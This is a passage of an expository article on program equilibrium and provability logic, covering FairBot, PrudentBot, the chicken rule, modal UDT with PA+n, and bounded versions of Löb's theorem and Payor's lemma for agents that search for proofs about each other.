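Critch and colleagues also drew a lesson for human institutions. If two institutions cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other, but are ready to defect once they can predict defection, greater openness may make them defect. Institutions about to reveal their inner workings should therefore consider adopting FairBot-like policies first.

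A LessWrong commenter accepted the mathematics but rejected this kind of application. The commenter would rather play someone who says "I'll defect if I know you will, otherwise I'll cooperate" than someone who says "I'll cooperate if I know you will, otherwise I'll defect". This is reasonable when neither player can prove much about the other, because both then fall back on their defaults, and CUPOD's default is to cooperate. The results for two FairBots and two CUPODs apply only when the players can find the proofs.

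### What FairBot costs

Slepnev objected that the designer of an agent like FairBot has favoured one outcome in advance. FairBot's rule mentions cooperation but not payoffs. If we changed the payoff table so that mutual defection had a payoff of 3 and mutual cooperation a payoff of 1, two FairBots would still cooperate, whereas two D-first agents would compare the payoffs and defect.

Every agent must do something at rank 0, and its designer decides what. The designer of Slepnev's agent chooses the order of the checks, which determines which opponents the agent cooperates with. But the D-first and C-first agents both use the payoffs when they play their own copies, whereas FairBot never uses them.

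FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 3 when it could have had 5. Barasz and colleagues think that seeing this as decent restraint toward a trusting opponent treats programs too much like people. In their deliberately silly example, you have a cold and are deciding whether to go out and infect your friends. The cold virus could have mutated and put you in hospital, but it hasn't. Formally, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma with an unconditional cooperator, yet nobody would infect their friends to reward the virus for not mutating.

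Barasz and colleagues proved that if PA proves that a level-0 agent cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that the agent cooperates with the unconditional cooperator. FairBot provably cooperates back with such an agent, and a level-0 agent's action can depend only on what is provable about its opponent's action against it, so the agent cannot distinguish FairBot from the unconditional cooperator. An agent that treats them differently has to check how its opponent plays against a third program, as PrudentBot does with an unconditional defector.

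A further problem arises if consulting the oracle lowers a program's payoff even slightly. Against FairBot, a program that always cooperates gets the same 3 that FairBot would, but without the deduction. A designer who expects to face that program, however, does better by submitting one that always defects. If designers can choose only FairBot, a program that always cooperates or one that always defects, and the deduction is more than 0 but less than 2, the only equilibrium without randomisation is for both to submit the program that always defects.

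### Agreeing on the order of the checks

Karl's D-first and C-first agents can also be repaired and still compare payoffs, if both designers use the same order of checks. Either order works, so the designers have to agree on one beforehand. They must also agree on what the action labels mean. If both programs check "action 1" first, but action 1 means cooperation for one player and defection for the other, then one program is D-first and the other C-first, as in Karl's pair.

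The agreement may not help if one player has more actions. Suppose two agents both check D and then C, but the second has a third action, walking away, which it checks last. Walking away gives both players 0. As before, a player whose opponent gives up gets what it would get if the opponent had defected.

| Rank | First agent | Second agent | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | D | D | 1, 1 |
| 1 | C | C | 3, 3 |
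| 2 | C | walks away | 0, 0 |
| 3 | gives up | C | none, 0 |
| 4 and above | gives up | gives up | none |

At rank 2 the first agent has finished its checks and cooperates because 3 is more than 1. The second agent still has to check its last action, walking away. When it does walk away, the first agent can no longer prove that cooperating yields 3, and gives up at rank 3. The second agent's expectation of 3 then fails too. The option of walking away is enough to end their cooperation, even though neither agent would ever benefit from taking it.

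Slepnev remarked that slightly unequal payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma would put some earlier agents "back to square one". Two D-first agents do not have this problem, because each compares only its own payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If both prefer mutual cooperation, they cooperate whatever the exact payoffs.

These agents fail when they prefer different outcomes. Suppose two players want to meet at place X or place Y. The first gets 3 at X and 2 at Y, the second gets 2 at X and 3 at Y, and both get 0 if they miss each other. If both agents check X first, they meet at X at rank 0 and at Y at rank 1. At rank 2, each compares payoffs of 3 and 2 and goes to its own favourite, so they miss each other. From rank 3 on, neither can prove a payoff for its favourite, and both give up.

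The designers could instead agree that each agent checks its own favourite first. The agents would then miss each other at ranks 0 and 1 and expect 0 from either place. Both rules are a "shared order", but neither makes the agents meet.

### The game of Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive straight. We can get suitable payoffs by swapping the payoffs 0 and 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each driver then gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. Each driver's best reply is therefore the opposite of what the other does.

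Two of Slepnev's agents with the same order of checks provably act alike, so both swerve. If their orders are opposite, one drives straight and the other swerves at rank 0, and they swap roles at rank 1. Each then expects 5 from driving straight and 1 from swerving. At rank 2 they crash, and from rank 3 on they give up. No pair of these agents ends with one driving straight and the other swerving.

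*Modal Chicken* looks for modal agents suited to this game. Its CarefulBot formalises "swerve if and only if the opponent doesn't". CarefulBot drives straight against a program that always swerves, and swerves against a program that never swerves and against a copy of itself. One rule that gives these results is to drive straight if PA proves that the opponent swerves, and otherwise to swerve. Another formalisation of the same idea, which we can call the bold version, reverses the default. It swerves if PA proves that the opponent drives straight, and otherwise drives straight.

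| Players | Rank 0 | Rank 1 and above | Final payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two CarefulBots | both drive straight | both swerve | 3, 3 |
| Two bold versions | both swerve | both drive straight | 0, 0 |
| CarefulBot and the bold version | CarefulBot drives straight, the bold version swerves | the same | 5, 1 |

CarefulBot and the bold version are the only pair here that ends with different actions, and the only pair whose result PA can prove. They form the same Löbian circle as two FairBots: CarefulBot drives straight if PA proves that the bold version swerves, and the bold version swerves if PA proves that CarefulBot drives straight. The bold version drives straight by default, but PA proves that CarefulBot drives straight, so the bold version swerves and gets only 1. With these two rules, the players can act differently only if their designers submit different programs, and who submits which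 program also decides who gets 5.

*Modal Chicken* also proposes AstuteBot, which reasons about whether its opponent can prove that it will drive straight. According to the post, AstuteBot drives straight against CarefulBot, which swerves, and two AstuteBots both swerve. The post is very tentative and ends with the caveat that all of it may be nonsense.

### Equilibrium selection

When a game has several equilibria, the players have to end up in the same one. Barasz and colleagues list games with more than one "superrational equilibrium" among their open problems. They note that when the natural analogues of FairBot play any finite game against each other, it becomes a coordination or bargaining game, but they don't show how to resolve it.

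In the meeting game, for example, an agent can aim for X by going there if PA proves that the other player does, and going to Y otherwise. An agent that aims for Y follows the same rule with X and Y swapped. Two agents with the same aim meet at the place they aim for. But an agent that aims for X and one that aims for Y have the same equations as FairBot and CUPOD, with X for cooperation and Y for defection, so each goes to the place the other was aiming for and they don't meet.

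An agent might first ask whether PA proves that the other player goes to X, and go there if so. If not, it asks the same about Y, and if neither is provable, it uses a default. Two such agents meet if they ask in the same order. If one asks about X first and the other about Y first, the first goes to X and the second to Y at rank 0, and they swap places at rank 1. From rank 2 on, neither can prove where the other goes, so both use their defaults. Karl's agents had the same difficulty with the order of their checks.

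Abram Demski, who works on decision theory, argued that UDT has no solution to this problem. He compared calculating what modal agents do to playing a repeated game in which each rank is a round. A boxed statement is true in a given round if its content was true in every earlier round. FairBot therefore plays Grim Trigger, which cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects forever. CUPOD, by contrast, defects until the opponent cooperates and then cooperates forever.

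Repeated games usually have many equilibria, good and bad. According to the folk theorem, players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the minimum the others could force on them. Demski concluded that the comparison turns the problem of trusting another agent into the problem of avoiding bad equilibria. He thinks players settle on an equilibrium by learning from experience, real or imagined. But a UDT agent tries to choose its policy before it learns anything about the other player. If two such agents meet, each tries to commit first so that the other has to adapt, and both end up deciding with as little information as possible. Demski presented this as an intuition and did not prove it.

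One reader replied that no player is best in every multiplayer game, because the best choice depends on who else is playing. Another explained that if a game has several equilibria and different opponents aim for different ones, no strategy is best against all of them. Demski answered that he wanted a theory in which agents reason about other agents in the same way as about the rest of the world, not a best strategy, and that UDT gave him no way to think about games like this.

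Barasz and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the search for a best agent, because for any agent there can be an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one. Even among modal agents, whenever two act differently against some modal opponent, there is another modal agent that cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. Their example is TrollBot, which cooperates with a program only if PA proves that the program cooperates with an unconditional defector. PA does not prove this of FairBot, so TrollBot defects against FairBot. FairBot defects too and gets 1, while a program that always cooperates gets 3 against TrollBot. Barasz and colleagues doubted that anything like TrollBot would arise naturally, but they had no formal criterion for excluding it.

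## Adding the assumption that the theory is consistent

Another repair keeps the agents' rules but gives the agents a stronger theory. PA+1 has Con(PA) as an axiom, so models in which PA is inconsistent no longer limit what an agent can prove. Slepnev's agent can use PA+1, because *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* defines the agent for any formal system S and mentions PA only as an example.

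We can still write such an agent in provability logic. PA+1 proves S exactly when PA proves "if PA is consistent, then S", so the question to the oracle becomes □(¬□⊥ → S). In the table of ranks, PA+n counts as proving S at a given rank if S is true at every lower rank that is at least n. Ranks 0 to n have no such lower ranks, so an oracle for PA+n answers yes to everything there.

### PrudentBot

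PA+1 can prove that FairBot defects against an unconditional defector, but PA cannot. Barasz and colleagues used this difference to design PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot but not with a program that always cooperates. PrudentBot cooperates if it passes two tests, and otherwise defects:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against an unconditional defector.

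The first test makes PrudentBot unexploitable if PA is sound, as FairBot's rule does for FairBot. The second excludes opponents that cooperate with everyone. When PrudentBot plays FairBot, we need an extra column for FairBot's match against the unconditional defector.

| Rank | FairBot against the defector | Second test | PrudentBot | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | yes | C | C |
| 1 | D | yes | C | C |
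| 2 and above | D | yes | C | C |

The second test succeeds at every rank, because FairBot cooperates with the defector only at rank 0, which PA+1 excludes. That leaves only the first test, which is FairBot's own rule, so PA itself proves that the two cooperate, by the same Löbian argument as for two FairBots.

Against the unconditional defector, PrudentBot also plays C at rank 0 and D at every higher rank. Two PrudentBots therefore pass each other's second test and cooperate.

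Against a program that always cooperates, the first test always succeeds. The second succeeds only if PA+1 proves the false statement that this program defects against the defector.

| Rank | First test | Second test | PrudentBot | Unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | yes | C | C |
| 1 | yes | yes | C | C |
| 2 and above | yes | no | D | C |

PrudentBot defects and gets 5, where FairBot would get 3. Proving this takes PA+2.

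If we weaken the second test by using PA instead of PA+1, PrudentBot and FairBot both end up defecting.

| Rank | FairBot against the defector | Weakened second test | Weakened PrudentBot | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | yes | C | C |
| 1 | D | no | D | C |
| 2 and above | D | no | D | D |

FairBot defects against the unconditional defector, but PA cannot prove this, so the weakened PrudentBot defects against FairBot. It defects against its own copy for the same reason. Using PA+1 for both tests would not help. PrudentBot would then cooperate with the defector at ranks 0 and 1, and PA+1 could not prove that PrudentBot defects against it, so the second test needs a stronger theory than the first.

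Barasz and colleagues note that using PA+n with n much larger than 1 in PrudentBot's second test lets it cooperate with more opponents and is just as safe. One such opponent is the agent with the formula □□q. It cooperates with an unconditional defector at ranks 0 and 1, so PrudentBot defects against it when the second test uses PA+1. If the test uses PA+2, the two cooperate.

But no modal agent that defects against the unconditional defector can cooperate with every opponent that would cooperate in return. Barasz and colleagues show this with a family of agents called WaitFairBot. For a given number K, WaitFairBot cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates. Since PA+K is in fact consistent, WaitFairBot follows the same rule as a FairBot that uses PA+K. But it defects at ranks 0 to K, where PA+K is inconsistent.

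Up to rank K, an opponent's oracle gives the same answers about WaitFairBot as about an unconditional defector. So an opponent that has settled on defecting against the defector by rank K also defects against WaitFairBot at rank K. PA+K then cannot prove that the opponent cooperates, so WaitFairBot keeps defecting at every higher rank. A FairBot that uses PA+(K+1) reaches mutual cooperation with this WaitFairBot, because the FairBot still cooperates at ranks K and K+1. The same FairBot does not reach mutual cooperation with a WaitFairBot whose K is large enough.

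### The D-first and C-first agents in PA+1

PrudentBot benefits from PA+1 because it uses the theory to check a fact about a third match. Karl's D-first and C-first agents gave up when they used PA. If both use PA+1 for the chicken rule and for the payoffs, they make these moves:

| Rank | D-first agent | C-first agent | Payoffs | What decides the actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | D | C | 5, 0 | chicken rule, first check |
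| 1 | D | C | 5, 0 | chicken rule, first check |
| 2 | C | D | 0, 5 | chicken rule, second check |
| 3 | D | D | 1, 1 | comparison of 5 for D with 0 for C |
| 4 and above | gives up | gives up | none | no provable payoff for D |

With PA+1, rank 0 no longer matters, but the oracle still answers yes to everything at rank 1. The agents again make opposite moves there, and the rest follows as before, one rank later. With PA+n, the same failure occurs n ranks later.

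PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency either, so it has models in which PA+1 is inconsistent. Adding Con(PA+1) as an axiom excludes these models but gives PA+2, which has the same problem. So does PA+ω, which contains the axioms of every PA+n. Gödel's theorem applies to every consistent theory that contains PA and whose axioms a program can list. The laws of provability logic also hold for these theories if they are sound, so we can read the box as "this theory proves" and reuse Karl's original table.

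Two D-first agents cooperate if both use PA or both use PA+1. But strengthening only one agent's theory from PA to PA+1 can end their cooperation, because their chicken rules then act at different ranks.

| Rank | D-first agent with PA | D-first agent with PA+1 | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | D | D | 1, 1 |
| 1 | C | D | 0, 5 |
| 2 | D | C | 5, 0 |
| 3 | gives up | D | none, 1 |
| 4 and above | gives up | gives up | none |

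Two FairBots avoid this problem because they cooperate at every rank, whichever of these theories they use. Designers of agents with the chicken rule have to agree on the theory as well as the order of the checks.

Using PA for the chicken rule and PA+1 only for the payoffs brings back spurious counterfactuals. In the plain choice between 5 and 10, suppose the agent checks 10 first in step 1, and later checks a payoff of 0 first when it looks for the payoff of taking 10. It takes 10 at rank 0 and 5 at rank 1. Provability in PA+1 doesn't depend on rank 0, so at rank 2 every payoff for taking 10 counts as provable. The agent records 0 for taking 10, takes 5, and does the same at every later rank. PA+1 proves that the agent doesn't take 10, but only proofs in PA trigger the chicken rule.

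### A better action that looks bad

A stronger theory sometimes helps a single agent. Benja Fallenstein posed a variant of the choice between 5 and 10 in which the agent gets 0 for taking 10 if PA proves that it doesn't take 10. Slepnev's agent took 5 in this variant, although any agent that takes 10 really gets 10.

Fallenstein studied this problem for modal UDT, which asks about the outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that provably leads to the one it is asking about. If it finds no proof at all, it takes a default action. In Fallenstein's version it asks about taking 10 before taking 5. Let S be the statement "if the agent takes 10, it gets 0". PA proves S as follows:

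1. Suppose PA proves S, and suppose the agent takes 10.
2. PA also proves that taking 5 pays 5, so the search stops before it gets to the outcome 0.
3. The agent therefore takes 10 only because PA proves that taking 10 pays 10, or that it pays 5.
4. Either of these contradicts S, so PA proves that the agent doesn't take 10.
5. By the rule of the problem, taking 10 then pays 0.
6. This argument shows, inside PA, that if S is provable, then S is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.

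Modal UDT therefore takes 5. Like Slepnev's agent, it takes 10 only in models where PA "proves" that it doesn't.

Fallenstein claimed that modal UDT takes 5 even if it uses a stronger theory than PA, but also that the proof works only for PA unless we change the problem as well. These claims conflict, and the ranks show that the second is correct for the agent as Fallenstein defined it. The table also includes a version of the agent whose first query is about taking 5. The payoff rule still refers to PA in every column.

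| Rank | PA, asks about 10 first | PA+1, asks about 10 first | PA+1, asks about 5 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | takes 10, gets 0 | takes 10, gets 0 | takes 5, gets 5 |
| 1 | takes 5, gets 5 | takes 10, gets 10 | takes 5, gets 5 |
| 2 | takes 5, gets 5 | takes 10, gets 10 | takes 10, gets 0 |
| 3 and above | takes 5, gets 5 | takes 10, gets 10 | takes 5, gets 5 |

With PA+1, the agent that asks about 10 first takes 10 at ranks 0 and 1, because its oracle answers yes to everything at both ranks. Since it took 10 at rank 0, "the agent doesn't take 10" no longer counts as provable in PA at rank 1, and the agent gets 10. PA+1 excludes rank 0, so from rank 2 on the agent can prove that taking 10 yields 10. If we change the payoff rule to refer to PA+1 too, the agent takes 5 again.

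The last column shows that the order of the questions matters here as well. The agent that asks about 5 first takes 10 for the first time at rank 2. It took 5 at both lower ranks, so PA "proves" that it doesn't take 10, and it gets 0. No PA+n helps this agent, because a higher n only raises the rank at which it first takes 10. The order also matters for Slepnev's agent. With PA+1 it takes 10 if its chicken rule checks 10 first, but if the rule checks 5 first, the agent takes 5 with every PA+n.

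### When a strong enough theory is sufficient

Fallenstein also proved that modal UDT gets the best possible outcome on a large class of problems, the *provably extensional* ones, if its theory is strong enough. A problem is provably extensional if GL proves that two agents get the same outcome whenever they take the same action. This is always true if the universe only runs the agent and never depends on what is provable about it. In the equations for such a problem, the letters for the agent's actions appear only outside boxes.

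By the optimality result for modal UDT, every provably extensional problem that we can write in provability logic has a number N such that modal UDT using PA+n gets the best outcome any agent can get whenever n ≥ N.

For each problem, Fallenstein's original version added an axiom to PA that stated the true outcome of every action. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a stronger version, suggested by a commenter. If a formal theory proves what some other decision theory does in a problem and what outcome it gets, modal UDT using that formal theory does at least as well. Fallenstein and Herreshoff then realised that the added axioms were unnecessary, because for every formula without propositional letters, some PA+n proves either the formula or its negation.

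The result follows from the ranks. For each action, the outcome of a program that always takes it is given by formulas without letters, so it settles at some rank. Let N be the first rank by which all these outcomes have settled. By extensionality, any agent that takes an action at rank N or later gets the same outcome there as the program that always takes that action. PA+N therefore proves the true outcome of every action.

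Modal UDT with PA+N checks, from the best outcome down, whether some action provably leads to that outcome. It can't stop at an outcome better than any agent can get, because it would then take that action and, since PA+N is sound, get that outcome. So it continues to the best outcome that an agent can get, finds an action that provably leads to it, and takes that action.

For example, suppose a safe action yields 5, and a risky one yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. Suppose also that modal UDT checks the risky action first. With PA, it takes the risky action only at rank 0, where that action yields 0. It takes the safe action at all higher ranks, so it ends up with 5. With PA+1, it takes the risky action at every rank and ends up with 10.

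PA+1 also corrects a mistake in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The D-first agent with PA cooperated with Contrary and got 3, although Contrary would have cooperated even if the agent had defected. Because Contrary defects only at rank 0, a D-first agent with PA+1 can prove that it gets 5 by defecting, and it defects. According to a comment under the same post, Fallenstein checked that the optimality result should also hold for modal UDT with a chicken rule.

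Fallenstein's variant of the choice between 5 and 10 doesn't meet the condition, even though every agent that takes 10 really gets 10. The problem is extensional, but not provably so. For example, one program always takes 10, and another takes 10 if PA is consistent and 5 otherwise. Both take 10 at rank 1. But the second program took 5 at rank 0, so PA "proves" at rank 1 that it doesn't take 10. It therefore gets 0 at rank 1, while the first program gets 10.

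The number N depends on the problem, and no single PA+n is enough for all problems. To show this, Fallenstein formalised an older argument that every decision theory fails on some fair problem. The "evil" problem for a decision theory computes what the theory would do in that same problem. It gives an agent 10 for acting differently and 5 for acting the same, so an agent that follows the theory always gets 5.

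With two actions, modal UDT using PA takes the first action at rank 0, the second at rank 1, and the first from then on. PA+2 proves that this agent ends up taking the first action. Modal UDT with PA+2 takes the second action in the same problem and gets 10, but it has its own evil problem, in which it gets 5.

### Why another reasoner breaks the condition

In Newcomb's problem, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, the universe can run the agent twice, so the problem is provably extensional. The match against Contrary is also provably extensional, because Contrary's action does not depend on the agent. But FairBot checks whether the agent provably cooperates, which puts the agent's action inside a box, and the proof of the optimality result no longer works.

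For Slepnev's agent, no PA+n leads to cooperation with FairBot. A D-first agent using PA+n, with n at least 1, defects at ranks 0 to n. FairBot therefore defects from rank 1 on. The agent eventually compares 1 for defecting with 0 for cooperating, so it defects and gets 1. A C-first agent first defects at rank n+1, when FairBot is still cooperating, and gets 5. At the next rank it defects again because it expects 5, but FairBot defects too. The agent can then no longer prove any payoff for defecting, and gives up. A program that always cooperates gets 3 from FairBot.

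Modal decision theories without the chicken rule have this problem too. Suppose one decision problem rewards an agent if PA proves that it takes action a, and another rewards it if PA proves that it takes action b. A program that always takes a gets the first reward, and one that always takes b gets the second, but no modal decision theory gets both rewards. At rank 0 every box is true, so the theory takes the same action in both problems, and PA cannot prove that it takes a in the first and b in the second.

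A decision theory can't get both rewards even if the problems refer to PA+1 or a stronger PA+n, contrary to what a commenter under *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* thought. Both problems give the reward at every rank up to n, whatever the agent does, so the agent's oracle can't yet distinguish them. The agent therefore takes the same action in both at rank n, and PA+n can't prove that it takes different ones.

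A more flexible design is escalating modal UDT, which moves to the next theory in the series PA, PA+1, PA+2, ... each time a search for a proof fails. Its later searches can then find proofs that the earlier ones failed, which a search in PA alone cannot do. The post disproves both parts of a conjecture about problems whose payoff depends on the agent's action and on what a predictor can prove about that action. The predictor uses a theory higher in the series than any the agent reaches, such as PA+100. According to the conjecture, the predictor would always foresee the agent's action, and the agent would choose the best action given a correct prediction.

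In the first counterexample, a safe action pays 5. A risky action pays 10 if PA+100 proves that the agent takes the safe action, and 0 otherwise. The agent asks about the risky action first and ends up taking the safe one. But up to rank 100, an oracle for PA+100 confirms every prediction, so the risky action pays 10 and the agent takes it. PA+100 therefore can't prove that the agent takes the safe action. PA+102 is the first theory in the series that can.

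The second counterexample swaps the 10 and the 0, which gives Fallenstein's variant with PA+100 in place of PA. The predictor now correctly proves that the agent takes the safe action, and the agent gets 5. A program that always takes the risky action gets 10. The agent doesn't take that action because its first search would have to prove that the action yields 10, which it can't do because its theory cannot prove that PA+100 is consistent.

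The post suggests getting a predictor that always foresees what modal UDT does by adding to PA all true statements up to some level of logical complexity. No program can list those axioms, so this predictor would need a stronger oracle than one for PA or any PA+n.

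## Replacing the oracle with a finite computation

No program can be a provability oracle, because no program can decide for every sentence whether PA proves it. But a program can check whether any text of up to k characters is a proof of a given sentence, and take a default action if none is. FairBot with limit k cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Löb's theorem does not settle what two of these programs do against each other, because it does not limit the length of proofs. The shortest PA proof that both cooperate might be longer than k characters.

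### Löb's theorem with a length limit

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem that keeps track of proof length. He counted characters instead of lines because a single line could be too long for any computer to store. The proofs may write numbers in binary, so that k takes about log k characters, and may use abbreviations, so that a long expression has to be written out only once.

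In *bounded Löb's theorem*, p(k) is a statement about a number k, and f is a computable function that grows fast enough. Suppose PA proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then there is a number K such that PA proves p(k) for every k greater than K.

How fast f must grow depends on how long proofs about proofs need to be. Let E(k) be a number of characters that is always enough to prove that a given k-character proof exists. Then f(k) must grow faster than E(c log k) for every constant c. Critch expects E(k) to be at most a fixed multiple of k in practical systems, because a computer can check a well-designed proof in time proportional to its length. In that case, f only has to grow faster than log k.

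The argument follows the usual proof of Löb's theorem. We choose a function g that grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that E(g(k)) grows more slowly than f(k).

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a statement L(k) that PA proves equivalent to "if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)".
2. Suppose L(k) has such a proof. Then PA can prove in at most E(g(k)) characters that it has one.
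3. Joining these two proofs gives a proof of p(k), which for large k has fewer than f(k) characters.
4. By the theorem's supposition, p(k) is then true. So PA has proved "if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)", which is equivalent to L(k).
5. Lines 1 to 4 are one proof for all large k, so their length does not depend on k. To prove L(k) for a particular k, we only have to fill in the number, which adds about log k characters.
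6. For large enough k, the result is shorter than g(k). So L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, and by line 4 p(k) is true.

Let p(k) be the statement "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, both FairBots find it and cooperate, so the theorem applies with f(k) = k. Two FairBots with limit k therefore cooperate whenever k is large enough.

Critch showed that such a limit exists but did not calculate it. It depends on the details of the proof system, and Critch and colleagues list calculating the necessary lengths among their open problems. We do know that doubling k doubles the space for a proof but makes the proof of cooperation only a few characters longer. For comparison, ten characters are too few to prove that an unconditional defector defects, but Critch and colleagues think a billion, or about 200,000 pages, should be more than enough.

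The time needed to find the proof is a separate problem. The search in their sample code goes through all strings made from an alphabet of 100 printable characters, and there are 10⁴⁰ such strings of length 20. But the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search, and if both programs try the proof of cooperation first, they finish almost at once. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two FairBots with a good search heuristic could cooperate on an ordinary computer. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), the Lean formalisation by Duclaux and colleagues includes an automated pipeline that writes cooperation proofs for pairs of programs. This is easier than having two agents find the proofs while they play.

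The result also holds when the programs act with some randomness. Critch and colleagues consider a FairBot that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one. When two of these programs with a large enough limit play each other, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, which is 90% if q is 95%.

### FairBots with different limits

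If two FairBots have different search limits, the one with the shorter limit may be unable to fit its opponent's code in a proof. A program's code contains its limit n, which normally takes about log n characters to write. A FairBot with a limit of 1,000 characters therefore cannot prove anything about an opponent whose limit is a random number with 2,000 binary digits, so it defects. Its opponent also defects, because it cannot prove the false statement that the first FairBot cooperates.

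Critch's cooperation theorem therefore gives each agent an allowance, G, on top of its proof-length limit. G depends on the length of the opponent's code. He calls an agent *G-fair* if PA proves that the agent cooperates whenever some proof no longer than its limit plus G shows that the opponent cooperates. If G grows fast enough, there is a threshold r such that any two G-fair agents with limits above r cooperate with each other, even if one limit is much larger than the other. If a proof about another proof is longer than that proof by only a fixed multiple, G can be seven times the square of the length of the opponent's code.

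FairBot cooperates only after finding a valid proof, so a longer search does not help an opponent exploit it. But CUPOD, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects, can be exploited if its search is too short. Against an unconditional defector, CUPOD cooperates and gets 0 with a limit of ten characters, but defects and gets 1 with a limit of a billion.

When FairBot and CUPOD play each other with equal limits, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, as they do with an oracle. Duclaux and colleagues proved this by exchanging C and D. Their theory has a constant for each action and an axiom that the two constants equal 0 and 1 in some order. Exchanging the constants turns every proof into another proof of the same length. It also turns FairBot into CUPOD, so the two programs must take opposite actions against each other. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect.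 This argument works for every limit and does not use Löb's theorem.

### What PA can prove about short searches

PA cannot prove that the oracle's answer was "no", but it can prove that a search through all texts of at most n characters finds no proof of a contradiction. There are only finitely many such texts, so a proof in PA can rule them out one by one.

A program that always stops takes the same action in every model of PA, and PA can prove what that action is. This includes models that contain a "proof" of a contradiction, because that proof is longer than any ordinary number of characters, so a search with an ordinary limit does not reach it. The remaining question is whether another agent can find the proof of the program's action within its own limit.

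For example, suppose Contrary defects if it finds a PA proof of at most n characters that it cooperates, and otherwise cooperates. If it defected, PA would have proved a falsehood, so it cooperates. PA can prove that Contrary cooperates by listing the whole failed search, but every such proof must be longer than n characters, or Contrary would find it and defect.

This also shows why proofs of consistency cannot be too short. If Contrary found a proof that it cooperates, it would defect, and PA could prove that it defects by checking the proof Contrary found. The two proofs together would give a contradiction of some length N. So if PA could prove in far fewer than n characters that it has no contradiction of length N, it could also prove in fewer than n characters that Contrary cooperates, which is impossible. If E is a fixed multiple, N is only a fixed multiple of n.

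In the 1980s, Pavel Pudlák bounded the length of the shortest PA proof that no PA proof of at most n characters reaches a contradiction. It has at least n^ε characters, for some fixed ε greater than 0, and at most polynomially many in n, far fewer than a list of all the texts of that length would need. Critch cites Pudlák's survey *The Lengths of Proofs* (1998).

These bounds show what FairBot and CUPOD do when one can search much further than the other. Suppose FairBot's limit m is large enough for it to list CUPOD's entire search. If CUPOD proved that FairBot defects, it would also have proved that FairBot's search fails, and hence that PA has no contradiction of roughly m characters. By Pudlák's lower bound, that proof is too long for CUPOD to find if m is large enough. So CUPOD finds nothing and cooperates. FairBot can prove this by listing CUPOD's search, so it cooperates too. If CUPOD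 has the much larger limit, the same argument with C and D swapped shows that both defect.

| Limits | FairBot | CUPOD | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | D | C | 5, 0 |
| FairBot's is much longer | C | C | 3, 3 |
| CUPOD's is much longer | D | D | 1, 1 |

The agent with the shorter search falls back on its default, and the other agent predicts this and does the same. FairBot therefore does better with a search as long as the other agent's than with a much longer one.

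A longer search can also replace a stronger theory. PrudentBot used PA+1 to prove that FairBot defects against an unconditional defector. If FairBot's proof search has a finite limit, PA alone can prove this, provided the proof is allowed to be long enough. Critch and colleagues left open whether a bounded PrudentBot exists. A natural design would use PA for both tests but give the second a much longer limit.

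Using different limits on proof length is harmful for the chicken rule when an agent looks only for short proofs that it does not take an action, but for much longer proofs about payoffs. PA can then prove within the longer limit that the chicken rule finds nothing. This lets PA prove which action the agent takes, with a proof that is too long to trigger the rule but short enough to produce a spurious payoff. The same problem arose when the agent used PA for the chicken rule and PA+1 for the payoffs.

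Spurious counterfactuals also affect bounded agents without payoffs. Critch and colleagues define an agent called DIMCID, which defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues used Löb's theorem to refute their easy example, that DIMCID cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. This opponent never defects, so the conditional is equivalent to "I defect". DIMCID therefore defects if it proves that it defects, and by the bounded version of Löb's theorem it finds such a proof if its limit is large enough.

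### Payor's lemma

Löb's proof uses a sentence L that refers to its own provability, and L is hard to connect to anything the agents do. Critch and colleagues asked whether the theorem can be proved without such a sentence. James Payor's lemma gives another way to get cooperation without one, though it does not answer their question.

*Payor's lemma:* if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

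1. PA proves x → (□x → x), since this is a tautology.
2. So PA proves □x → □(□x → x).
3. With the supposition, this gives □x → x.
4. Since PA proves □x → x, it also proves □(□x → x).
5. By the supposition again, PA proves x.

The proof of this lemma needs neither the diagonal lemma nor the fact that PA proves □S → □□S. To apply the result to a group of agents, let x be the statement that everyone in the group cooperates. Each agent cooperates if PA proves □x → x, which says "if it is provable that everyone cooperates, then everyone cooperates". The agents' code then gives □(□x → x) → x, so by the result above PA proves that they all cooperate.

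With an oracle, this rule is equivalent to cooperating if PA proves that everyone cooperates, because PA proves □x → x exactly when it proves x, by Löb's theorem. Payor's lemma has a simpler proof than Löb's theorem, which should make cooperation easier to find with a limited search.

But the length limits must be chosen carefully. Suppose an agent looks for a proof of at most k characters that "if x has a proof of at most m characters, then x". Against an unconditional defector, x is false, and PA can prove that x has no proof of at most m characters. The conditional is therefore provable, and Pudlák's upper bound limits the length of its proof. If k is much larger than m, the agent finds this proof, cooperates with the defector and gets 0. However, line 2 of the lemma requires k to be at least slightly larger than m. We can't tell from Pudlák's bounds alone whether any choice of limits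 avoids cooperating with the defector and is still long enough for the short proof.

### Running the opponent

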